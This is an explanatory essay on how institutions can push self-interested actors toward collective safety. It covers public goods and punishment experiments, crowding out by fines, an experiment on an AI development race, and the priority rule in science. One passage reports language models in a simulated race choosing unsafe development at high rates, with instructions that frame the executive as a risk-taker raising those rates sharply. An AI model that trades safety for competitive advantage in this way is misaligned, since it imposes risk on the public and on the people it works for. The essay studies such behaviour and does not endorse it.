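# Institutions that reward acting for the common good, and whether they can make self-interested actors serve collective safety

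## Why self-interested actors supply too little safety, and what an institution can change

Scientific societies, licensing boards, inspectorates, trade associations and treaties all try to get people, firms or states to act for the good of a group, even when that means giving something up. Some use money, and others use medals or the threat of expulsion. Social scientists call such arrangements institutions, meaning the standing rules of a group together with the people who apply them. It is hard to tell whether an institution's rewards and penalties are big enough to change the behavior of someone who was not already inclined to behave well. It is harder still to tell whether membership contributes at all to its members' good conduct.

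Institutions that reward acting for the common good address a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed. An actor who enjoys the common benefit without contributing a share is a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

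### Four players and a common pool

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a game that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in the laboratory. Four players hold 20 tokens each. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, how many tokens to put into a common pool, and keeps the rest. Every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including any who put in nothing. So a player ends the round with

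20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

A token in the pool is worth 1.6 tokens to the group and only 0.4 to the player who gave it. For a player choosing between giving everything and giving nothing, the results look like this:

| Of the other three players | Tokens if this player gives 20 | Tokens if this player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| all three give 20 | 32 | 44 |
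| two give 20 | 24 | 36 |
| one gives 20 | 16 | 28 |
| none gives | 8 | 20 |

If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each ends with 32. If none does, each ends with 20. If only one keeps his tokens, he ends with 44 and the other three with 24. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 more tokens by keeping his 20, because contributing them returns only 8 to him. If all four care only about their own tokens, they therefore all keep them, and each ends with 12 fewer than if everyone had contributed.

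The problem is worse in larger groups, as Hume suspected. When forty players split the same 1.6 tokens, each gets back 0.04 per token contributed, so a player who contributes everything loses 19.2 tokens instead of 12.

In the four-player game, a player does better by contributing if the reward for contributing, or the expected penalty for holding back, is more than 12 tokens. If inspectors catch a free rider with probability p and the fine is F, the expected penalty is pF, so pF must exceed 12. This assumes players care only about their average payoff; risk-averse players can be deterred by a smaller fine. With certain detection, a fine of 13 is enough. If inspectors catch one free rider in two, the fine has to exceed 24, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 120.

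That last fine could not be collected in full, because a lone free rider holds only 44 tokens. Once the chance of detection falls below 12/44, or about 27 percent, no fine will deter free riding. Companies face the same limit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a firm can lose no more than it is able to pay, and so may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more. The fine also has to grow with the number of tokens withheld, so that the expected penalty exceeds 0.6 for each one. If it falls only on players who give nothing, everyone will give one token and keep nineteen.

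Rewards and penalties of the same size give a player the same incentive, but whoever runs the scheme must pay rewards when all goes well and impose penalties only when it does not. An outside sponsor who rewarded each of four contributors with 13 tokens would spend 52 tokens a round, while full cooperation adds only 48 to what the group would otherwise have. The group could raise the money from its own members instead, but then somebody has to make them pay the levy. A credible fine costs only the inspectors' wages in a round when everyone contributes. Those wages are a real loss, and the encyclopedia's entry on free riding describes enforcement as exchanging one free rider problem for a more tolerable one.

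Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, concluded that rewards suit tasks that need a few volunteers, while punishments suit tasks that need everybody. Oliver also warned that groups tend to use punishment unevenly and in cycles, and that it can create enough hostility to destroy the cooperation it enforces.

Safety in a competitive industry can have this structure. When one firm cuts its testing to reach the market sooner, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up in roughly the market positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. Part of the resulting harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so even a firm that counts its own losses carefully will spend too little on preventing it.

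Some collective action problems should not be solved. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but it benefits their customers. Firms that learn to cooperate on safety also learn some of what they would need to run a cartel.

### When a promise helps

The four-player game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays best whatever the other player does. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who are each better off confessing, though both would do better if both kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. Defecting alone pays most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. In the table above, these payoffs are 44, 32, 20 and 8.

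The incentives change if the pool pays out nothing unless all four players put in everything, just as a single polluter can spoil a lake for everyone around it. A player whose three companions contribute now gets 32 by joining them and 20 by holding back, so there is no temptation to hold back. Players may still do so out of fear, because if even one of the others holds back, the contributors get nothing. This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, in which cooperating pays best if the others cooperate too. The outcome therefore depends on whether players trust each other to contribute.

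Contributing can require a lot of trust. It is the better bet only if the chance that all three others will contribute is above 20/32, or 62.5 percent. If they decide independently, a player must be more than 85 percent sure of each one. A player who gives each of the others a 50 percent chance of contributing has one chance in eight of getting 32 tokens. That is worth 4 tokens on average, far less than the certain 20 from not contributing. Lack of trust alone can therefore lead four well-meaning players to keep their tokens.

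The main solution here is a conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if named others do the same. A player who says "I will put in 20 if the other three do" risks nothing by saying it. The others can believe the promise because keeping it will bring the player 32, while breaking it will bring 20.

In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise is nearly worthless. Once the other three have paid in, keeping it brings 32 tokens and breaking it brings 44. Everybody can work this out in advance, so nobody wants to pay first. Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the one who gets help first has no reason to return it, so both lose their harvests. Some philosophers have tried to rescue the promise by imagining players who can see each other's intentions. The encyclopedia's entry on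 the dilemma grants that firms and states may be easier to read than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public, but it also raises the question of why anyone would act on a visible intention when ignoring it earns more. For the promise to hold, there has to be a penalty of more than 12 tokens for breaking it.

Repeating the game can deter players from holding back, even without an inspector. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability w, and the players contribute until somebody holds back, after which nobody contributes again. A player who holds back gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and then loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), which exceeds 1 when w is above one half. So if another round is more likely than not, a player who holds back loses more than they gain, on average.

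In theory, this fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, whatever happened before it. That removes the reason to contribute in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Real people mostly don't reason this way until the end is close.

Repetition doesn't guarantee a good result either. If the others are never going to contribute, a player does best never to contribute, however long the game lasts. Theorists have proved that a long enough game has stable outcomes at every level of cooperation from none to complete. There is also no single best way to retaliate. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both of the computer tournaments that made it famous in the 1980s but came fourteenth out of fifty in a similar one later. Repetition turns the dilemma into something close to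 an assurance game, with one good stable outcome and one bad one, so conditional commitments become useful again.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the players can see when someone has held back. They must also tolerate a crude punishment, since a player who stops contributing hurts the innocent members along with the guilty one. There must also be a next round. A disaster that ends the industry leaves no later rounds, and Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid technical progress could have a similar effect by making the contest more like a single play.

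### Five levers

An institution can change any of these numbers. The simplest ways are rewards and penalties. Rewards need not be cash. The economist Mancur Olson noticed that trade unions offer members private benefits such as cheap insurance, so that people join for the insurance and pay the union its dues. A penalty, or sanction, can be anything from a reprimand to expulsion.

Esteem is a third incentive an institution can use. Someone has to go to the trouble of imposing fines and awarding prizes, which creates a free rider problem of its own. *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit 2000) argues that esteem avoids this problem. People care what others think of them, and others form opinions simply by watching, so an esteem incentive (a reward or penalty that consists in what others think of the actor) takes no effort to give.

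Esteem has limits that matter for institutional design. People earn it only for behaviour that others see. It is also comparative, because people judge each other against what is normal in their group. In Brennan and Pettit's example, where nearly all dog owners clean up after their dogs, one who doesn't attracts real contempt. Where few people tidy the pavement outside their house, someone who does is admired. Esteem therefore rewards those who adopt a good practice early and later punishes those who still haven't, but it gives little to the ordinary member who does what everyone else does. It also can't be bought outright, since nobody can decide to think well of someone in return for a fee, although people can choose to give or withhold attention, a good word, or their company.

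Brennan and Pettit also consider a problem raised by the philosopher Jon Elster, that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". They think it applies less widely than it seems to, since a pianist who is plainly showing off still shows that she can play. It does apply to virtues such as honesty, where the wish for applause undermines the evidence. A company that advertises its conscience is closer to that case, and Frank and Pettit, in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, accept that competing firms are hard to govern through esteem. They suggest, among other things, public commitments by senior leaders and a stronger professional identity for the people inside the firm, who can feel shame even if the firm can't.

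The fourth lever is the choice of members. If a group can refuse or expel free riders, its contributors mostly deal with other contributors. In experiments by the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes, people who meant to cooperate did better when everyone was free to sit out a round, and people who meant to cheat generally did worse. But expulsion only hurts free riders if the group can keep its benefits from outsiders, and no group can keep clean air from a polluter.

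The last lever is pooling losses. Suppose the four players agree to pool all their tokens at the end of the round and divide them equally. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so it now adds 0.15 to the giver's own share, and contributing benefits the giver even without inspectors or fines. A lone free rider would end with 29 tokens instead of the 32 they would get by contributing like the others. Pooling makes members more careful about harm that used to fall on others, but it also makes them less careful about harm that used to fall on themselves, a familiar problem with insurance.

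In some groups, one member's failure damages all the others, a condition called shared fate. An accident at one firm, for example, frightens the customers and regulators of every firm. Shared fate does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat in a single round, but it makes a general breakdown worse for everyone, which matters when the game is repeated. If the payoff when nobody contributes falls from 20 tokens to 10, cooperation can hold with a 36 percent chance of another round, where before it needed a chance slightly above 50 percent. Shared fate also gives members a selfish reason to watch each other.

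### Who joins

Suppose thirty of an industry's hundred firms are careful because their owners are careful people. Somebody founds a safety association, and those thirty join. A year later, the members have far fewer accidents than the other seventy firms, even though no firm has changed how it operates. The difference is a selection effect, meaning it comes from who joined rather than from anything membership did to them.

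*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) illustrates selection bias with a badly designed medical trial. If people choose for themselves whether to take a new drug, the sick will take it and the healthy will decline. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives no reliable evidence about the drug, and might well make a good one look harmful. Selection can likewise make an institution look better or worse than it is, depending on who has reason to join.

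Von Stein studied a clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty in which governments promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27 percent less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years before they signed, and that from then until they signed, they behaved much like countries that already had. After correcting statistically for motives that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that signing itself had little effect.

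Governments that lifted their restrictions before signing may still have been responding to the Fund, because its officials pressed them to reform first in order to qualify. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. That seems logically right, but anyone who claims that a treaty constrains states still has to show it, and high compliance is not enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with treaties because they wrote them to require little more than they would have done anyway.

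The best way to test whether an institution changes its members' behavior would be to assign membership by lottery, but hardly any institution does that. Without a lottery, the useful evidence comes from members who had no choice about joining, or from rules that tightened after members had joined. Comparing members' behavior before and after they join also helps, if the comparison starts early enough to include changes they made in order to get in.

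An institution that only screens may still be worth having in an assurance game, where the problem is not knowing who will contribute. A credible list of contributors can be enough to bring in everyone who was holding back out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, free riders would still get 44 tokens and have no reason to change.

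## What experiments show about reward, punishment and voluntary cooperation

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who plays under which rules, so self-selection is mostly not a problem. Fehr and Gächter used the four-player game to test whether people free ride less when the others can punish them. In half of the rounds, the game worked as before. In the other half, each player saw what the other three had put in and could then pay to reduce their earnings. One punishment point cost one token and took away 10 percent of what the target had earned that round. Later points cost more, and all ten together cost 30 tokens and took away everything the target had earned that round.

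Punishing brought the punisher no material benefit. Players knew how many rounds there would be, and the screen showed the others' contributions in shuffled order so that nobody could build a reputation. In one version, players also moved to new random groups after every round, so if a free rider reformed, the benefit would almost certainly go to someone other than the punisher. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would punish, and allowing punishment would change nothing.

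In fact it changed a great deal. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, of the 112 Zurich students who took part:

| Groups | Punishment possible? | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | no | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group every round | yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | no | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout | yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the stable groups, 53 percent of players gave nothing in the last round without punishment, and 82.5 percent gave all 20 tokens in the last round with it. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and fell in the first round after they removed it. The same students played under both rules, so this can't be a selection effect.

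The punishments were large enough to make free riding unprofitable. In the stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut the player's earnings by 68 percent. At that rate, a lone free rider's earnings would fall from 44 tokens to about 14, compared with 32 for contributing.

In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 sequel, where no two players met twice, people who had given more than average imposed about three quarters of the punishments on people who had given less. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, and the players they questioned reported strong feelings about free riders. So the second free rider problem, about who will bother to punish, was less serious in the laboratory than theory predicted.

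Without punishment, contributions fall even though many people are willing to give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who try to match what others give but fall slightly short. If everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to 1.3 by the tenth round, although nobody set out to free ride.

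### Choosing to live under sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose their rule, unlike Fehr and Gächter, who imposed one. Having a choice is closer to joining a professional body or a trade association. In their 2006 experiment, players decided before each of thirty rounds whether to join a group without sanctions or one whose members could pay to reward and punish each other. Only about a third chose sanctions at first, and those players also gave more from the start. This kind of self-selection makes studies of real institutions hard to interpret.

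By the end, though, nearly everyone else had also left the group without sanctions, and players generally raised their contributions when they moved. Seven laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants, against 84 in the original, and replicated the result by every criterion they had set in advance. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006) similarly found that players often set up a central body to impose sanctions when they could.

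This finding is harder to apply to industry, where free riders often lack the selfish reason to join that they had in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. In that experiment, each group shared its pool only among its own members, so a free rider had to join the group with sanctions to benefit from what it produced. A chemical firm that stays out of a safety association still benefits if the association makes the public less afraid of chemical plants.

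### Rewards against punishments

Rewards might do the same job as punishment without destroying wealth. The biologist David Rand and colleagues compared the two in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009). Their players stayed in the same groups of four and could recognize each other from round to round. In some groups, players could pay 4 units to take 12 from another player. In others, they could pay 4 to give another player 12, and in the rest they could do either. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishments did and left the players richer. In the groups with both options, rewards were associated with higher contributions and earnings, while punishments lowered earnings without raising contributions.

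Part of the advantage in earnings comes from the game's exchange rates. Each reward adds 8 units to the players' total earnings and each punishment removes 16, so a group that rewards will be richer than one that punishes even if both contribute the same amount. Two players who reward each other every round gain 8 units apiece whether or not they do anything for the group. Prize money creates no such net gain, because a prize of £12 costs somebody £12. Esteem might, since praise can benefit the person who receives it far more than it burdens the person who gives it.

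Rewards and punishments increase cooperation by about the same amount in experiments. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a 2011 meta-analysis by the psychologists Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, pooled 187 results. Punishments raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both worked better when they cost something to hand out. Punishment also worked better in groups that stayed together than among strangers, which is encouraging for industries where the same few firms deal with each other for decades.

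### Punishing the generous

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, and this turns out to matter. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. Players stayed in the same group for ten rounds under each rule, and a token spent on punishment took three from the target. These are the average contributions in six of the cities:

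| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five it made no significant difference. Students in every city punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed much more in how often players punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Contributions were lower where this was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the cities.

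Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of the punishment of generous players. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a big contributor and retaliate in the next round. Other motives probably played a part, such as a wish to come out ahead of the others or resentment of people who make everyone else look bad. People who see generous players punished also have less reason to be generous.

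Students punished the generous more in countries where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This correlation comes from a small number of places that differ in many other ways, so it can't show what causes what. Still, peer pressure worked best in these data where the law was already strong, which goes against the common hope that self-regulation can make up for weak law. An industry body whose members can punish each other may need some protection for its strictest members, who are the obvious targets for retaliation.

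### When a fine makes things worse

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from day-care centres in Haifa. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a twenty-week study of ten centres, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents picked up their children late. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six centres and changed little at the other four. It stayed high after the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

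This is crowding out, in which a payment or fine weakens a moral or social motive. Suppose being late is worth b shekels to a parent, and guilt about keeping the teacher waiting feels as bad as losing g shekels. Without a fine, the parent is late whenever b is greater than g. A fine of f shekels reduces the guilt to h, so the parent is late whenever b is greater than h + f. The fine makes lateness more likely if g − h is greater than f. For example, a 10-shekel fine does this if it removes more than 10 shekels' worth of guilt. Lateness didn't fall again after the fine was removed, so the guilt apparently didn't come back, at least not in the few remaining weeks of the study.

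Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that didn't involve parents' consciences. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they kept coming late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine showed them that the worst outcome was a bill for 10 shekels. Under either explanation, a regulator who introduces a small penalty can replace a stronger deterrent. The study doesn't show that a large fine would have failed, and the arithmetic suggests it would have worked.

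The economist Samuel Bowles explained such cases in general terms in a 2008 article in *Science* and in his book *The Moral Economy* (2016). He argues that incentives interact with moral motives because people read meaning into an incentive, whereas economists usually assume that it simply adds to existing motives. A fine or bonus can suggest that whoever set it distrusts them, or that the act is an ordinary purchase in which self-interest is acceptable. It can also make people feel controlled, which spoils the satisfaction of doing the right thing freely. People who grow up with such incentives may also develop different values.

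The same account explains why incentives sometimes strengthen moral motives. In 2002, after a publicity campaign that presented littering with plastic bags as wrong, Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags, and within weeks their use fell by about 94 percent. Shoppers who paid the tax did so in front of their neighbours. Bowles contrasts the Irish case with Haifa, where the fine came with little moral explanation. Punishment by peers can also convey a moral message. Herrmann and colleagues note that even punishment points that cost the target no money can lead low contributors to give more.

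An incentive is more likely to support conscience if the people subject to it think it is fair and see it as a judgment on bad conduct. The crowding out of conscience should matter less where there was little of it to begin with. A firm that already treats safety purely as an expense has no guilt to lose, so its behavior depends mostly on the size of the expected penalty.

### A race between two companies

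Public-goods games leave out the pressure to get ahead of a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put it in. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also paid a small sum:

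| This player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied companies took 50 each. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for instance, choosing unsafe in half the rounds meant a 30 percent risk. Losing companies kept the small sums they had earned and faced no risk of a setback.

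It helps to work out what was at stake over a race of exactly nine rounds. These are one player's average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both stay safe. But even at the 90 percent level, a single unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and adds about 40 units if the rival doesn't respond. Much of the danger comes from both players repeatedly acting on this strong incentive to edge ahead.

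Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer choices at 90 than at 60. They found no clear sign that players' appetite for risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, affected how often they chose the unsafe option, though they had predicted this too.

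The rival's choices did seem to matter. When the two players were roughly level and one had just chosen safe, that player's odds of going unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the first results. In their preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

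The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of going unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just gone unsafe, the estimate points the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to do it again. It seems that people tended to match a reckless rival, but it is still unclear whether being behind makes them reckless.

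### Language models in the same race

Han and Fernández Domingos then joined a larger team that had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game against copies of themselves (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human figure was 56 percent.

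The averages do not show how differently people and models played. At every risk level, some people almost always played safe and others almost always played unsafe, while most models stuck to a narrow pattern. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. This was a sensible response to the payoffs, and its play changed more with risk than the human players' did.

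Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models showed no common pattern in races with three to five players either. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but only if its instructions were neutral or cautious, while GPT-5.4-nano played much the same way in any position.

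It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models they compared with people may well do better. For now, the results are more useful for writing instructions for AI agents than for predicting how AI companies will behave.

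### From players to firms

The prize in the race with human players was worth £2. Other laboratory games have put up to three months' income at stake, but no experiment has involved sums close to what a leading AI company could gain or lose. Higher stakes could make people more or less careful, because they increase both the temptation to cut corners and the loss from getting caught. An unsafe choice in the race could also ruin only the player who made it, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to protect the public.

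Players in the punishment games saw exactly what everyone else had contributed, for free. A rival company's spending on safety is much harder to see, and how much safety it buys is even harder to judge, because a large safety team may do poor work. If companies can't tell who is free riding, they may punish the wrong one or nobody.

A student in an experiment who is angry with a free rider can spend a token to punish them without answering to anyone. An executive may be just as angry with a competitor, but has to justify the expense of punishing it to a board and, if several competitors act together, to the antitrust authorities. Someone therefore has to give the firm a reason to punish and a lawful way to do it.

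## Science: paying researchers in credit for giving their findings away

Academic scientists compete hard, mostly for credit rather than money. Under a convention called the priority rule, the first to publish an important result gets the credit for it, and anyone who reaches the same result a month later gets less. Credit leads to grants, promotion and prizes, so an ambitious researcher gains by giving knowledge away.

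A researcher could keep a finding secret and use it to get ahead on the next problem. But colleagues can't credit a finding they haven't seen, and waiting gives a rival more time to publish first. So the researcher publishes, and others who use the finding give credit by citing the discoverer. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, by the biologists Ronald Vale and Anthony Hyman, divides the process into disclosure and validation, in which other scientists judge whether the work is accurate and important. In biology, a journal article usually combines disclosure with a first round of validation.

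The sociologist Robert Merton (1942) set out the ideals behind this system as four norms in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism), treat findings as common property ("communism"), put the advance of knowledge ahead of private advantage (disinterestedness), and withhold belief until they have examined the evidence (organized skepticism). Common ownership leaves discoverers with only recognition, and Merton thought this explained why they fight so bitterly over credit. Newton and Leibniz quarrelled over calculus, and in the 1980s the American and French governments had to settle a dispute over who discovered HIV.

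Merton used the term "disinterestedness" to describe how science controls scientists' behavior, rather than their personal character. Some people explained the apparent rarity of fraud in science by supposing that unusually honest people become scientists. Merton saw no good evidence for that and credited the scrutiny of fellow experts, which makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

Merton did not count frauds, however, and later evidence makes scientists look less honest. In 2009, Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys of scientists and found that about 2 percent admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, and up to a third admitted to less serious questionable practices. The priority rule gives researchers little reason to do the work of checking one another's findings.

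### Paying for something nobody can price

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why a society might want to reward researchers with credit for giving their findings away. Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Charging for it is also wasteful, because one person's use of a theorem leaves just as much for everyone else. A sponsor could pay researchers by the hour instead, but can't easily tell hard thinking from idleness.

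Dasgupta and David (1994) argued in *Toward a new economics of science* that the priority rule avoids much of this. The reward comes only after disclosure, when other experts can judge the result. It goes to the first discoverer because a second discovery adds little and might be a copy. But researchers bear a lot of risk, since someone can work for years and come second. Universities reduce this risk by also paying a salary for teaching. Credit also doesn't pay for laboratories, and in an earlier paper, Dasgupta and David (1985) concluded that open science would continue to need public subsidy.

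### Does ambition spread researchers out?

Philosophers have credited the rule with a second benefit, which is that it spreads researchers across different theories. If every researcher worked on the theory that looked most likely to be true, they would all work on the same one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that researchers who want credit will also take up neglected ideas, because these offer a better chance of being first.

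In a hypothetical example, ten researchers want to solve a problem. The established approach has an 80 percent chance of being the right one, and a new approach has the other 20 percent. Anyone working on the right approach has a 50 percent chance of being able to solve the problem, and everyone who can solve it is equally likely to solve it first.

| Researchers on established / new approach | Chance that somebody solves it | Chance of credit, per person on established approach | Chance of credit, per person on new approach |
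|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 79.9% | 8.0% | – |
| 9 / 1 | 89.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 8 / 2 | 94.7% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 6 / 4 | 97.5% | 13.1% | 4.7% |

If all ten start on the established approach, one of them can raise their chance of credit from 8 percent to 10 percent by switching. A second would lose by following, because their chance would fall from 8.9 percent to 7.5 percent. So selfish researchers settle at nine and one. That is much better for the group than ten and none, but well short of the best division, six and four. Someone who moves from the new approach back to the crowded one mostly takes credit from colleagues there, and has no selfish reason to consider their loss.

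Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, went further than Kitcher and explained the rule itself as a way to divide effort efficiently among research programmes. Both arguments hold only if researchers know roughly what the odds are and where everyone else is working, which they often don't in secretive fields. The comparison is also a little unfair to unselfish people, because ten researchers who cared only about solving the problem and could coordinate would choose six and four.

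Researchers who come second still get some credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race to publish a protein's structure got less attention than the winners but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. A smaller penalty for coming second gives researchers less reason to spread out across different problems, but also less reason to rush.

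The philosopher Felipe Romero raises a more damaging objection in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). The argument for the priority rule assumes a problem is solved once somebody announces a solution. If many announced findings are wrong, the community also needs people to repeat the work, which the rule discourages.

### A race that lowered quality

Researchers who fear that a rival will publish first may cut corners. Charles Darwin complained that naming species after whoever first described them put "a premium on hasty and careless work". The effect is hard to measure in most fields because nobody has an objective score for how carefully a scientist did an experiment.

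Structural biology does have such scores. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how detailed the data are and how well the model fits. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) combined three of these measures into a quality index for about 20,000 newly solved structures.

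They counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own structure of the same or a very similar protein when the first team's came out. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit. They also estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the prediction only on facts researchers could know before starting, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

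Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. In ordinary laboratories, the high-potential proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist to check whether high-potential proteins attract careless researchers. The high-potential structures were still worse, by about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Most of the drop in quality therefore comes from how researchers treat a promising project rather than from who takes it on.

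Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty, shrank the quality difference by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also used structural-genomics researchers as a comparison group. These researchers work in publicly funded groups that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they care less about being first. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

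Structural-genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations further in the ordinary laboratories. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The difference in quality is hard to explain only by the possibility that more patient people may have chosen to join the structural-genomics groups, because they should then have done better work on low-potential proteins too.

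The evidence is weakest on the races themselves. In a direct comparison, structures that ended up in a race were about as good as the others. Hill and Stein reply that researchers respond to the rivals they fear, while the archive shows only the rivals who turned up. They instead compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. The structures of human proteins were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, but attributing that gap to competition assumes that human proteins differ in no other relevant way.

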